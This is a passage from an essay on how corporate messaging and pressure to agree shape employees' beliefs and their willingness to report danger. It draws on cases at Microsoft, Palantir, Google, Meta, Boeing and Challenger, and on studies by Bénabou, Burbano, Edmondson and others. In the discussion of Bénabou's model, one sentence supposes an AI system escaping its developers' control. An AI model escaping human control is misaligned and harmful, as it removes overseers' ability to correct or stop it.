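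The filter followed protests by No Azure for Apartheid, a group that wanted Microsoft to end its Israeli contracts. (Azure is the company's cloud service.) Joe Lopez, an employee, had interrupted a speech by chief executive Satya Nadella and then sent a mass email to colleagues explaining why. Microsoft fired him. Nolan (2025), in *Microsoft is reducing ‘politically focused emails’ after employees discovered messages mentioning ‘Palestine’*, quotes the company as explaining that protesters had sent several emails to tens of thousands of people within a couple of days. Microsoft called such unsolicited messages inappropriate and said it already had an opt-in employee forum for discussing various issues.

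This is a reasonable objection to mass email, but Microsoft could have addressed it by limiting the number of recipients. If the filter worked as employees described, it would also have blocked a note from one engineer to another about a customer in Gaza, while letting through a mass email on any other subject.

A less obvious drawback of the opt-in forum is that undecided colleagues never find out how many others object, because the people who join mostly care about the dispute already. On the coastguard team, this would be like letting the two open doubters talk only to each other.

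Earlier that month, Microsoft had published an internal review that found "no evidence" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to harm people in Gaza. The company admitted in the review that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In his email, Lopez called the company's denial a lie. Colleagues who never received the email could still read the company's review.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store files of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited this use, and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September Microsoft's president told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.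 He credited The Guardian's reporting, which drew partly on sources whose information Microsoft said it could not get itself.

The protesters were therefore right to doubt the May review, at least about how much Microsoft could know. They wanted the company to sever its business ties with Israel, but it only cut off certain services to one unit. Their influence on that decision is hard to judge. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* mentions concerns from employees, shareholders and the public, but the formal review began only after the newspaper report.

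Microsoft treated the protests as a security problem. Day and Ford (2025), in *Microsoft Asked FBI for Help Tracking Palestinian Protests*, reported that the company had asked the Federal Bureau of Investigation for help, flagged emails containing words like "Gaza" and deleted some internal posts. Some protesters had disrupted company events, so Microsoft had a legitimate reason to plan for more disruption. But an employee who only wanted to ask about the contracts could still have concluded that the subject was dangerous to raise.

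In November Microsoft gave employees a new way to report suspected breaches of its policies on developing and deploying technology. According to a memo published by GeekWire, they could report anonymously through "Trusted Technology Review", a section of an existing portal, and the company promised to follow up. Microsoft also said it was strengthening the human rights checks it makes before signing some contracts.

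This works better than a mass email for reporting a risk, but employees can't see what their colleagues have submitted. A hundred employees could report the same contract, each believing she was the only one. Microsoft could reduce this problem without exposing anyone by telling staff how many reports it receives on each subject and what it does about them.

### Palantir's seven-day limit

In January 2026, Palantir employees used Slack to question the company's work for ICE. Soon afterwards, Palantir began deleting conversations in the #palantir-in-the-news channel after seven days. A member of the cybersecurity team said the reason was leaks, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Palantir dropped its infamous manifesto a while back*, a summary of WIRED's reporting. Employees asked why the company was removing "relevant internal discourse on current events".

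WIRED's quotations from Palantir's Slack channels show that the company did have leaks, and staff at a military contractor who discuss the news could easily reveal something about a customer's operations. Deleting messages offers only partial protection. Someone can still photograph a message on the day it appears, but a person who decides to leak in June can't hand over everything written since January.

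The rule also removes managers' replies. If a manager wrote in the channel that Palantir's software had played no part in a raid, an employee who learnt otherwise a month later could not quote the assurance. A colleague returning from two weeks' leave might not know that anyone had asked about the raid. When employees wanted to know about the missile strike on an Iranian school at the end of February, the rule would already have removed the channel's January conversations, and with them the evidence of how many people had been worried that month.

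Palantir told WIRED that it prided itself on "a culture of fierce internal dialogue". Tangermann, who quotes the statement, adds that the company makes staff sign non-disparagement agreements and forbids them to talk to the press. The deletion rule is known to cover only one channel, so employees may have had lasting discussions elsewhere. The company could also have kept managers' answers on a permanent internal page while deleting the surrounding discussion. Employees could benefit from a record of what their managers have told them, much like the log in Palantir's ICE software.

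### What employees may write down or study

A company can also discourage employees from recording their worries, as Google did for legal reasons. In late 2008, as regulators examined its advertising deal with Yahoo, executives sent staff a confidential memo advising them to avoid speculation and sarcasm and to "think twice" before writing to one another about "hot topics". San Jose Inside's *How Google Spent 15 Years Creating a Culture of Concealment* quotes another instruction from the memo: "Don't comment before you have all the facts".

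Google gave employees more detailed advice in *Five Rules of Thumb*, an undated guide that later became a trial exhibit. The company told them not to estimate its market share, to avoid words such as "crush" and "leverage", and to assume that regulators would see every document. Its lawyers' concern was reasonable, because a joke about killing a competitor can look like a plan in court. They cited a Microsoft employee's threat to "cut off Netscape's air supply".

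From 2008, Google deleted employees' chats after 24 hours unless someone changed the setting, and it kept doing so after receiving notice to preserve evidence for an antitrust case. It also trained staff to add a lawyer to sensitive emails so that the company could claim legal privilege and withhold them. ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'* reports that in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He imposed no sanctions because he could rule against the company without them.

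Another court did sanction Google over missing messages, in a case about its app store. Radical Compliance's *Google Promises Compliance Overhaul* (2025) reports that the company has since promised to keep better records as part of a $500 million settlement with shareholders. A judge entered the final judgment in October 2025 and kept the power to enforce it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025). Google had already started saving chats by default in 2023, but Xataka On relays a report that some employees then moved to WhatsApp groups that delete messages automatically.

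All these rules grew out of lawsuits, mostly about competition, and the rulings don't show that the rules stopped anyone from reporting a danger. But a general habit of waiting for all the facts before writing would be bad for safety. The coastguard engineer has to write to colleagues to get the facts she lacks about small boats after dark. If she feels obliged to involve a lawyer first, she will probably write to fewer people, or to nobody.

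Google also placed limits on research. In 2020 it added a review for papers on "sensitive topics", including China, COVID-19, location data and bias in Google's own services, according to Dave and Dastin's Reuters report, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020). The company told researchers that "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, legal or reputational issues. The report also describes a draft paper that raised concerns that systems that recommend content could promote disinformation and unfair results. A senior manager told the researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges.

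A company can reasonably check what it publishes under its own name. But its engineers also read these papers, and one who works on video recommendations may learn about a problem from a colleague's paper. Google could soften the published version to protect itself and still inform its staff by circulating the original draft internally.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged to the US Congress that company lawyers had discouraged researchers from collecting some kinds of evidence about the safety of children using its virtual-reality products, and had vetoed or edited parts of their work. One former researcher, Jason Sattizahn, said that a manager had ordered the deletion of a recorded interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality.

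Meta denied suppressing research and said the whistleblowers had assembled a few examples into a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022, including some on young people's safety and well-being. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete any data they collected about children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

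The number of studies doesn't rebut the allegation, which was about what researchers could ask and write down. Meta's privacy duty might have required it to delete the recording, but would not have prevented a researcher from keeping an anonymized note that a family had reported adults propositioning a young child. Without such a note, an engineer deciding how strictly to check users' ages could search the company's research, find nothing and reasonably conclude that nobody had seen a problem.

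## Whether company messages change what employees believe

An engineer who searches her company's research for a problem and finds nothing may wrongly conclude that the problem doesn't exist, even if nobody has tried to persuade her. It is harder to establish whether arguments also change employees' beliefs. Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a technology company sent a memo to some employees but not others and compared their views afterwards. The closest studies are of other kinds of workers, or of people who weren't at work.

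Changes in belief are also hard to measure. Suppose 60 of the 100 people working on the coastguard software approve of the contract, and after a company campaign the next staff survey shows 75% approval. The head of the division couldn't tell from that figure why approval had risen. The campaign may have convinced 15 of the 40 objectors. Those 15 may still object, but have given the answer they thought their managers wanted. Or 20 objectors may have resigned and nobody changed their answer, which would leave 60 supporters among 80 people.

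The difference matters for safety because employees who comply without believing the memo may still report a fault. Those who resign are no longer there to raise their doubts, and those the memo convinced will report nothing, even if it misled them.

### Employers' political messages

The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez estimated from a national telephone survey, in *Turning Americans into Employee Voters*, that perhaps one in four American employees had ever heard from their managers about voting, candidates or policy. In a survey he ran in April 2015, described in ZNetwork's *Employer Political Coercion*, 13% of workers reported messages about specific issues or candidates, and another 11% had only been encouraged to register and vote. About 7% of all workers said the messages made them uncomfortable or threatened consequences such as job losses or plant closures. Most of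 those contacted did not feel intimidated, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *When Bosses Recruit Employees into Politics*.

Some workers thought the messages had influenced them. In a news report reprinted by the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 3, 47% said they gave in to a boss's political pressure at least occasionally. Fifteen per cent said a message had made them more likely to vote for the employer's candidate, and the same share had written to lawmakers supporting the employer's position. These must be percentages of the workers whose employers had contacted them, since only about a quarter of all employees had been.

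Hertel-Fernandez warned that such self-reports aren't definitive evidence that the messages caused anything. Workers who already liked the candidate may give the message too much credit, and those who gave in may be too embarrassed to admit it. The surveys also can't distinguish workers who were persuaded from those who merely complied. A manager can ask to see a letter to a lawmaker, so a worker might write one just to stay out of trouble. But because votes are secret, workers who only wanted to please the boss had no need to vote as he wished. The 15% who reported an effect on their vote are therefore weak evidence that some messages did persuade.

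In *Office Politics*, Hertel-Fernandez argues that workers with less bargaining power are more likely to respond to an employer's message. If so, scarce AI specialists should be less likely to respond than most employees, but more likely to when their company is laying people off. His surveys covered the whole workforce and asked about elections and legislation, which managers know no more about than anyone else. When a technology company's memo is about its own product, engineers may trust executives more, or less if they built the product themselves. Unlike voters, they also have no secret ballot on a company's contract, and managers can read what they post about it.

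### Arguing for an assigned side

Experiments with student debaters provide much better evidence of changed belief. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2021) reports field experiments at four international tournaments, with 473 debaters and 19 motions. The tournaments randomly assigned teams to argue for or against each motion. After the debaters had prepared for 15 minutes, and just before they spoke, the researchers asked them how likely certain factual statements were to be true. Each statement would help one side if it were true. For example, when the motion was that the house regrets the European Union's introduction of freedom of movement, one statement concerned the share of British people who saw more drawbacks than advantages in Europe's zone without border checks.

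Debaters also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. The researchers rewarded accurate answers with a better chance of a cash prize, so a debater who skewed her answers to favor her own side could expect to reduce her chance of winning it.

After the 15 minutes, debaters who had to argue for a motion rated the facts that favoured it 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did, and were 5.9 points more confident that it would win elsewhere. Both gaps are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Each gap is the difference between two opposed groups, so a typical debater had moved about half as far from a neutral view. Across all the outcomes, the average effect was about a fifth of the average effect in earlier laboratory studies.

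The effect was small but persistent. After the debaters listened to the other side for an hour, they could list more of its arguments, but the gaps between the two sides' beliefs didn't clearly shrink. Raising the prize from €5 to €50 made no clear difference either. On the second day of the online tournaments, the gap in factual beliefs was still about 80% as large as it had been right after the debates. More experienced debaters showed roughly half as much bias about facts as the others, but just as much about their side's chances.

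The researchers also let debaters divide money between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. The side a debater had to argue made no clear difference to how they divided it before the debate, and a small difference afterwards. This was the last and most complicated question on the form, so some debaters may have answered it carelessly. If the pattern is real, though, people's views of the facts change more easily than their moral commitments. An engineer who has to defend the coastguard contract could still think it wrong to turn boats back, but come to believe that the software works better at night than it does.

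Because debaters were assigned sides at random and paid for accuracy, Schwardmann and colleagues can largely rule out compliance and departure as explanations. It is less clear whether their result applies to scripted answers. Part of the effect arose because debaters thought up more arguments for their own side and did not correct for that imbalance. An employee who reads a prepared answer to a relative does not have to think up any arguments. In a 1956 experiment, Bert King and Irving Janis found that students who improvised a talk changed their opinions more than students who read one aloud.

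Scripts therefore probably persuade the people who write them more than the people who recite them. At Palantir, the writers may include the privacy team, which also has to look for faults. An employee who recites a script to a relative may become more convinced of the company's position if the relative argues back, because she will have to think of her own reasons once the script runs out.

Debaters can drop their side when the tournament ends, while employees may defend a product for years and are paid by the company that sells it. That could make self-persuasion stronger at work. But employees also sometimes see the product fail, a correction that debaters don't get from 15 minutes in a debating room.

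### Bénabou's model of shared denial

People may also deceive themselves because the truth is unpleasant. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou built a mathematical model of when such self-deception spreads through an organisation. Everyone receives the same news about a shared project. Each person either accepts bad news or puts it out of mind, perhaps without noticing the choice, and then decides whether to keep working on the project. Nobody has private information, so people can't learn anything about the project by watching their colleagues.

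A person's eventual payoff is

θ × [αe + (1 − α)E]

where θ is the value of the project, e is 1 if she works on it and 0 if she doesn't, and E is the share of her colleagues who work on it. The weight α is the part of her payoff that depends on her own work, and the rest depends on theirs. Working costs her c. After good news the project has the value θH. After bad news it has the lower value θL, which in the dangerous cases is negative, so that carrying on does harm.

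People also feel hope or dread while they wait for the outcome. Bénabou models this by adding s times their expected payoff to their utility. Someone who puts bad news out of mind feels better for a while but keeps working on a failing project. If she faces the news, she avoids that mistake but must wait knowing how her colleagues' mistakes will hurt her.

An employee who accepts bad news has nothing to dread if her colleagues respond to it by stopping work. If they carry on, she will share the damage whatever she does, and the more damage they are doing, the more tempting it is not to know. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle. The effect reverses when misplaced effort is useful, as it may be on a losing sports team. Her colleagues' optimism then makes the bad news less bad and easier to face, so their denial makes her less likely to deny it too.

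Let q be the probability of good news. Realism and denial can each sustain themselves in the same group if

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

and if people care about hope to a middling degree. The right-hand side is the harm a person suffers from colleagues who carry on regardless. The left-hand side is the difference that the news makes to the project's value, multiplied by the chance that the news is bad.

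Suppose a team has a 90% chance of good news, and its project is worth 10 if it is sound and −20 if it isn't. Working lowers each person's payoff by 1, and hope has a weight of 0.3. To keep the sums simple, later payoffs count in full and forgetting carries no penalty in itself. If only 20% of a person's payoff depends on her own work, the left-hand side is 0.1 × 30 = 3 and the right-hand side is 0.8 × 20 = 16, so denial can spread. If 90% depends on her own work, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 × 20 = 2, which is less than 3, so denial can't spread.

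The table shows what she can expect after bad news, assuming that denying the news restores her 90% confidence that the project is sound.

| Share of payoff from own work | Her response | Colleagues face the news | Colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Face it | 0 | −20.8 |
| 20% | Deny it | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| 90% | Face it | 0 | −2.6 |
| 90% | Deny it | −16.8 | −18.9 |

When an employee's own work accounts for 20% of the outcome, she does best by copying her colleagues. If they deny the news and she faces it, she loses 16 to damage from their work and another 4.8 to dread. If she joins them in denial, she loses 20 plus the cost of her work, but gains 2.1 in hope. Either realism or denial can therefore last in the team. When her own work accounts for 90%, she does best to face the news whatever her colleagues do, because her own work would cause most of the damage.

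If executives keep spending on a doomed product, engineers may lose their jobs, but executives lose little when an engineer works harder than the product deserves. The engineers' peace of mind therefore depends on the executives' judgement much more than the reverse. Bénabou shows that when this imbalance in a hierarchy is large enough, subordinates adopt their leader's denial or realism, even if the leader sends no message. In such a company, a memo would matter mainly as a sign of how its leaders respond to bad news.

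Unlike people in pluralistic ignorance, who hide their doubts, people in this model lose them. Bénabou cited evidence from the financial crisis that such optimism can be sincere. Mid-level managers who worked on mortgage securities were more likely to buy a house at the peak of the bubble than either property lawyers or analysts who covered other industries. People who were only pretending to trust the market would hardly have put their own money into it. But this doesn't show that the managers got their optimism from their bosses, since optimists may have chosen to work in mortgages. Bénabou acknowledged that no one had yet formally studied such thinking across a whole firm.

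The model fits technology companies in some respects. Many employees own shares in their employer, so much of their wealth depends on colleagues' work, as it did at Enron, where employees held on average 58% of their pension portfolios in company stock. But Bénabou expects denial to spread most where people have few ways to leave, and a sought-after engineer can find another job. The model also assumes that the harm falls on the group itself. Harm to the people whose boats the coastguard turns back affects employees' payoffs only if they care about those people, so the model explains why staff overlook a failing product better than why they are indifferent to outsiders. It would better fit a danger to everyone, including staff, such as global warming, which is Bénabou's example, or an AI system that escaped its developers' control.

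### Messages that backfire

Employees who reject a message may also do less for the employer who sent it. Vanessa Burbano, a management scholar, recruited about 780 freelancers on the job site Upwork and asked for their opinions on social issues, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. A second, apparently unconnected employer then hired the same people. It told some that it was for or against gender-neutral bathrooms, and told others nothing. Compared with those told nothing, workers who disagreed with the employer's stance did worse work and less optional work, while those who agreed did no better.

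Burbano describes three earlier versions of her study, *The Demotivating Effects of Communicating a Social-Political Stance*, in its online appendix. In one, 863 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small online tasks, each learned that their employer supported President Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement, that it denounced the withdrawal, or only that it was changing its name. They could then enter up to 30 extra items of data for no pay. Workers who disagreed with the employer entered 6.8 items on average, 35% fewer than the 10.5 in the group that heard only about the name. In a later version with 980 workers, the drop was 26% and only weakly significant when the message didn't mention Trump, and there was no clear drop when it did.

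The version with 168 translators on Upwork is more useful on the question of belief. Its main result, an 80% drop in optional work, rests on only 14 people who said they disagreed. But Burbano also asked the translators what they thought of Trump's climate policy after they had heard the employer's view. Disagreement with the policy, on a five-point scale, averaged 4.2 among those who had heard nothing about the climate, 4.8 among those whose employer had denounced the policy, and 3.4 among those whose employer had supported it, so a couple of sentences from an employer had apparently changed people's minds.

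Three to six months later, Burbano hired some of the translators again under a different company name and repeated the question. Among the 12 whose first employer had denounced the policy, disagreement fell by one point. Among the seven whose employer had supported it, disagreement rose by about half a point. Burbano concluded that some translators had probably adjusted their answers to suit the employer, although they had already been paid and she had told them that their answers wouldn't affect future work. The samples are tiny, and some opinions may have drifted, but few other studies can distinguish feigned agreement from real belief. The translators who claimed to agree tended to have lower incomes and charge lower rates, which fits Hertel-Fernandez's argument about bargaining power.

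Uncontroversial messages can backfire too. For *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired more than 1,500 workers and found that 24% more of them shirked their main duties when the firm took up a social cause. They attribute this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse elsewhere. Yet Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about an employer's charitable giving made workers more willing to do extra work, especially those who cared most about helping others. Both results can hold because being willing to do extra work is different from being honest about one's main duties.

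The workers in these experiments all did short jobs for a stranger, with no colleagues, promotion or shares to consider. The experiments also mostly measured effort, and a drop in effort suggests resentment but doesn't show whether anyone reconsidered the issue. If salaried engineers react similarly, a memo defending a contract could leave objectors unpersuaded and less willing to do anything beyond their duties. They might then report fewer faults in other teams' work, since doing so is often not part of their job.

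### Facebook's morale surveys

Facebook had far more chances to persuade its staff than any of these employers, since Mark Zuckerberg was still answering their questions every week in 2018. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported on an internal survey that nearly 29,000 employees had completed. Only 52% were optimistic about the company's future, down from 84% a year earlier. The share who thought Facebook was making the world better had fallen from 72% to 53%, and the share who were proud to work there had fallen from 87% to 70%.

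During that year, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, Bosworth's memo on growth leaked, and the share price fell steeply from its July peak. Many employees owned shares, so the fall in price may explain much of the lost optimism. It explains less well why so many stopped thinking that the company did good.

The surveys show that executives' frequent messages weren't enough to outweigh a year of bad news. They don't prove that the messages had no effect, because nobody knows how far trust would have fallen without them. Departures can't easily explain the fall, because when disillusioned employees leave, average trust among those who stay goes up. Nor can employees telling their employer what it wanted to hear, since thousands were evidently willing to give an unwelcome answer.

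A later survey suggests the same. BuzzFeed News reported that in October 2020, 51% of employees thought Facebook had a positive effect on the world, down 23 points from May. Between the two surveys, employees walked out over Trump's post, advertisers joined a boycott, and a presidential election drew closer. A drop that large within half a year looks more like a reaction to events than the result of steady company messaging.

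### Telling belief from compliance and departure

Bénabou contrasts his model with two others in which staff seem to share a leader's view without having changed their minds. In Canice Prendergast's model, employees guess what their manager thinks and slant their reports to match. In Eric Van den Steen's model, people choose employers who share their views, so a manager with a strong vision ends up with staff who already agreed with it.

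Such sorting can begin before anyone is hired. In an experiment for *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a firm and advertised jobs to more than 1,100 job seekers. They measured a social message's effect on who applied separately from its effect on how people worked, and found that it did change who applied. A company that constantly talks about its mission may therefore have a staff who already believed in it when they applied.

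Far fewer Google employees signed the 2026 letter on military work than signed the 2018 Maven petition. Some may have accepted Demis Hassabis's case for such work, and others may have objected but kept quiet. The known resignations and dismissals over military work are far too few to account for the difference. Ordinary turnover could account for more of it, because many of the 2018 signers will have left by 2026, and some of their replacements joined after Google dropped its weapons pledge. Signature counts can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

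A company could test whether its messages change what employees believe by having an outside body survey the same employees before and after a campaign, without passing on individual answers. The survey could also include employees who left. The company would learn more by sending the memo to some randomly chosen teams two weeks before the rest. Some of the questions should have answers that can be checked. For example, the head of the coastguard division could ask her engineers what percentage of small boats the software detects after dark, then have somebody test it at night. Comparing their answers before and after the memo with the test result would show whether their estimates had become more or less accurate.

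## How pressure to agree affects reports of danger

An engineer may know how often the coastguard software misses small boats at night and still have no influence on whether crews rely on it. Her warning may not reach the people who decide. Some of her colleagues never notice the misses, because a memo praised the trials and they saw no reason to run their own after dark. Others notice but assume any camera struggles at night, and some recognise a danger but keep quiet. If she tells her manager, he may report upwards only that performance "varies with light conditions". The head of the division may even read a full account and decide it doesn't justify a delay.

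Pressure to agree can do damage at every stage, so urging staff to speak up solves only part of the problem.

### Missing a danger or getting used to it

People often miss a danger because nobody with the right knowledge is looking for it. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture by an expert panel. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, published the panel's findings in 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, which draws on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. When Boeing developed its 757 and 767, specialists in how pilots use and misread a cockpit worked closely with pilots and engineers around Seattle. Reorganisation, downsizing and the move of Boeing's headquarters later eroded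 the specialists' influence. Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding this expertise.

A company can also make its staff less alert to problems by assuring them that someone else is checking for them. The coastguard memo did this when it mentioned the ethics committee's review. For *Power and Play*, Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024) interviewed members of AI teams at two companies. One researcher said that ethical issues weren't his job because a specialist committee handled them. Another member of his team considered this division of labour "a huge problem".

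The sociologist Diane Vaughan explained in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) how experts can examine a danger repeatedly and still stop seeing it as one. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket because the rubber O-rings that should have sealed it failed in the cold.

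Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been finding damaged O-rings since 1981. Each time, they analysed the damage, concluded that the joint would still hold and recorded the risk as acceptable. Each safe flight that followed seemed to confirm their judgement and made them more willing to accept somewhat worse damage the next time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, most of the people involved followed the rules and believed the joint was safe enough. She rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule.

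This is one scholar's interpretation of a single disaster, but it explains why engineers wrote openly about the O-rings for years without stopping the flights, which fear can't explain. It also differs from the shared denial in Bénabou's model, because the engineers studied the bad news instead of putting it out of mind, and drew the wrong conclusion from a run of lucky flights.

Smaller problems can become normal in much the same way. The researcher Anita Tucker watched 26 nurses in nine hospitals. About once an hour, each nurse ran into a problem such as missing supplies or information. The nurses got round 93% of these problems with a quick fix and mentioned only the rest to anybody who might have stopped them from happening again. The nurses were skilled and dedicated, and their hospitals had good reputations for nursing, but the nurses were too busy to treat every missing drug as a sign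 that something was wrong with the pharmacy.

AI engineers may do the equivalent by calling a problem an exception. A participant at one of the companies Widder and colleagues studied said some engineers answered ethical concerns with "that's an edge case, that's never going to happen". Sometimes they will be right to do so, since no team can investigate every remote possibility. But if the coastguard's engineers judged only by daylight trials, they could call small boats after dark an edge case, even though smugglers may well prefer to cross at night.

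People can also talk themselves out of a correct judgement. A woman without an engineering background described to Widder and colleagues her reaction when an engineer seemed wrong: "he's been here 20 years, maybe I'm wrong". Deferring to experience is usually sensible, but a confident statement by a senior engineer can lead a colleague to drop a doubt without voicing it.

### Keeping quiet about a known danger

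Amy Edmondson discovered by accident how much the number of reported errors depends on people's willingness to report them. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) describes her study of eight hospital units, where detected drug error rates were higher in units whose staff thought more highly of their nurse manager and their unit. She had expected units with better leadership and relationships to make fewer errors.

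Edmondson concluded that the rate reflected both the errors people made and their willingness to report them. An observer who had not seen the error counts or survey answers then visited the units and also found that staff in some talked about mistakes much more openly than staff in others. In Edmondson's later paper on work teams, a nurse on one unit said the drugs were so toxic that "you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager", while a nurse on another unit of the same hospital said, "You get put on trial!"

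Eight units are too few to prove the point, and the better-led ones could conceivably have made more errors. The pattern remained when Edmondson allowed for how ill the patients were, so sicker patients don't explain it. For the head of the coastguard division, this means that a fall in fault reports after her memo could reflect either better software or engineers reporting fewer of the faults they find.

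In her study of work teams, Edmondson found a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match) between psychological safety and learning behaviour, such as discussing errors, when team members rated both. The correlation fell to 0.60 when managers outside the team rated the learning behaviour instead. The drop suggests that people who liked their team rated everything about it highly, but 0.60 is still a strong relationship. Neither figure establishes whether the safety or the learning behaviour came first, since a team that discusses errors without anyone suffering for it will probably come to feel safer.

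For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their superiors. Twelve of the 40 mentioned fear of being labelled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer" as a reason for keeping quiet. Eleven mentioned fear of damaging relationships, ten a belief that speaking up would achieve nothing, and nine retaliation or punishment.

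The sample was a small group of volunteers from business-school classes, so the exact percentages matter little. But if the order is roughly right, a company that bans retaliation deals with only part of the problem. No policy can stop colleagues from finding someone tiresome, and that matters to an engineer who needs other teams' help to do her job. An internal persuasion campaign could make critics seem more tiresome without mentioning dissent, because criticising a product that most of the staff are enthusiastic about also spoils their mood.

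Feeling powerless can also make people withhold more of their concerns, according to an experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, described in NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. The effect was weaker when a supervisor seemed open to hearing those concerns. The engineers on the coastguard project might therefore keep raising concerns with an approachable manager even if they believed they couldn't influence the contract itself.

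Much of the research on speaking up about physical danger comes from hospitals. *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals* (Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen, 2014) reviewed 27 articles, and a wider review, *Speaking up to prevent harm* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019), covered 48. The wider review lists 256 factors that researchers had linked to speaking up or keeping quiet. These include the speaker's experience, the attitude of leaders, and features of the hazard, such as how fast an incident unfolds.

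People's predictions about whether they would speak up are a poor guide to whether they do. Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, gave 1,013 cancer nurses and doctors descriptions of colleagues' mistakes. Between 74% and 96%, depending on the details, said they would speak up to a supervisor who failed to check a prescription. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) summarises earlier research in which people typically raised only about 44% of their concerns. These figures come from different situations, so the gap between them doesn't show how often people fail to do what they said they would. But a company that asks its engineers whether they would report a fault will probably overestimate how many would.

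### Enthusiasm in AI teams

Widder and colleagues studied 12 people in three company teams, two at an American technology company and one at a European media-streaming company, along with four members of an activist group. Each team played a card game in which players imagine what could go wrong with an AI product. The researchers then asked in separate interviews how the game compared with the team's usual discussions of ethics.

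One participant at the streaming company said that when someone presented a new technology at a "large forum" meeting, people posted thumbs-up emojis and filled the chat with praise, which made it "hard to kind of speak out". Nobody had forbidden criticism or threatened her. Pluralistic ignorance can easily arise in such a meeting, because people who aren't impressed generally post nothing.

This is one person's account, and the problem may be less common than it sounds, but others in the study described related pressures. A woman at the American company had heard that she was "too negative at work" and now saved her disagreements for the subjects she cared about most. A woman on another team there raised a concern only if she thought it was "significant enough". A rule like that saves time, but it excludes the faint early signs of a fault.

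A manager's presence had mixed effects. One participant said she wouldn't raise the surveillance software on company laptops in front of managers. But a team of ethics specialists that played the game with its own manager reported that they hadn't filtered what they said, and one member said she knew she could "share freely" with the group. Several other teams had refused to take part because their work was too sensitive. The teams that agreed were probably more open than most, so criticism may be harder elsewhere.

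### How a warning weakens on its way up

Employees who speak up often choose their words to suit the listener. Milliken and colleagues cite experiments and surveys from the 1960s and 1970s in which subordinates played down bad news when reporting to superiors. They seemed most likely to do this if they wanted promotion or distrusted their boss, though the evidence was inconsistent. If an engineer says the software misses one boat in three after dark, each manager who passes this on has a reason to make it sound a little less alarming. A listener two levels up can't know what the engineer first said.

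On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that the company advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA managers attacked the evidence. Thiokol's staff then left the call to talk among themselves, and a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers reversed the company's advice and approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. The officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the argument.

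Noort and colleagues cite a 1991 analysis that attributed the Challenger disaster partly to self-censorship by Thiokol's staff after pressure from NASA. Vaughan put more weight on NASA's standards of argument. The agency expected numbers, and Thiokol's engineers had too little data to prove that cold caused the damage, so their warning looked like a hunch. Both explanations fit the events of the evening before the launch. The engineers spoke up, then fell silent once their own managers had overruled them. People listening at other sites couldn't see the engineers in Utah and could reasonably have taken their silence for consent.

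Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but NASA's demand for proof that night made its engineers feel they had to show it was unsafe. This should worry software companies, because a campaign that presents a product as proven can have the same effect. If the head of the coastguard division has told everyone that the software works, an engineer who doubts it needs better evidence than the memo offered.

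The FAA panel found that Boeing employees preferred to take safety concerns to their own managers and doubted that Speak Up, the company's online reporting system, would keep them anonymous as promised. Telling a manager can be the quickest way to get something fixed, but the panel couldn't verify that anyone recorded such reports or dealt with them systematically, so senior leaders had no dependable way to spot a pattern. Some managers who decided on pay and promotions could also end up investigating reports about their own part of the company. If staff trust them, formal dissent channels can get a warning past a reluctant manager.

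### When leaders hear a warning and dismiss it

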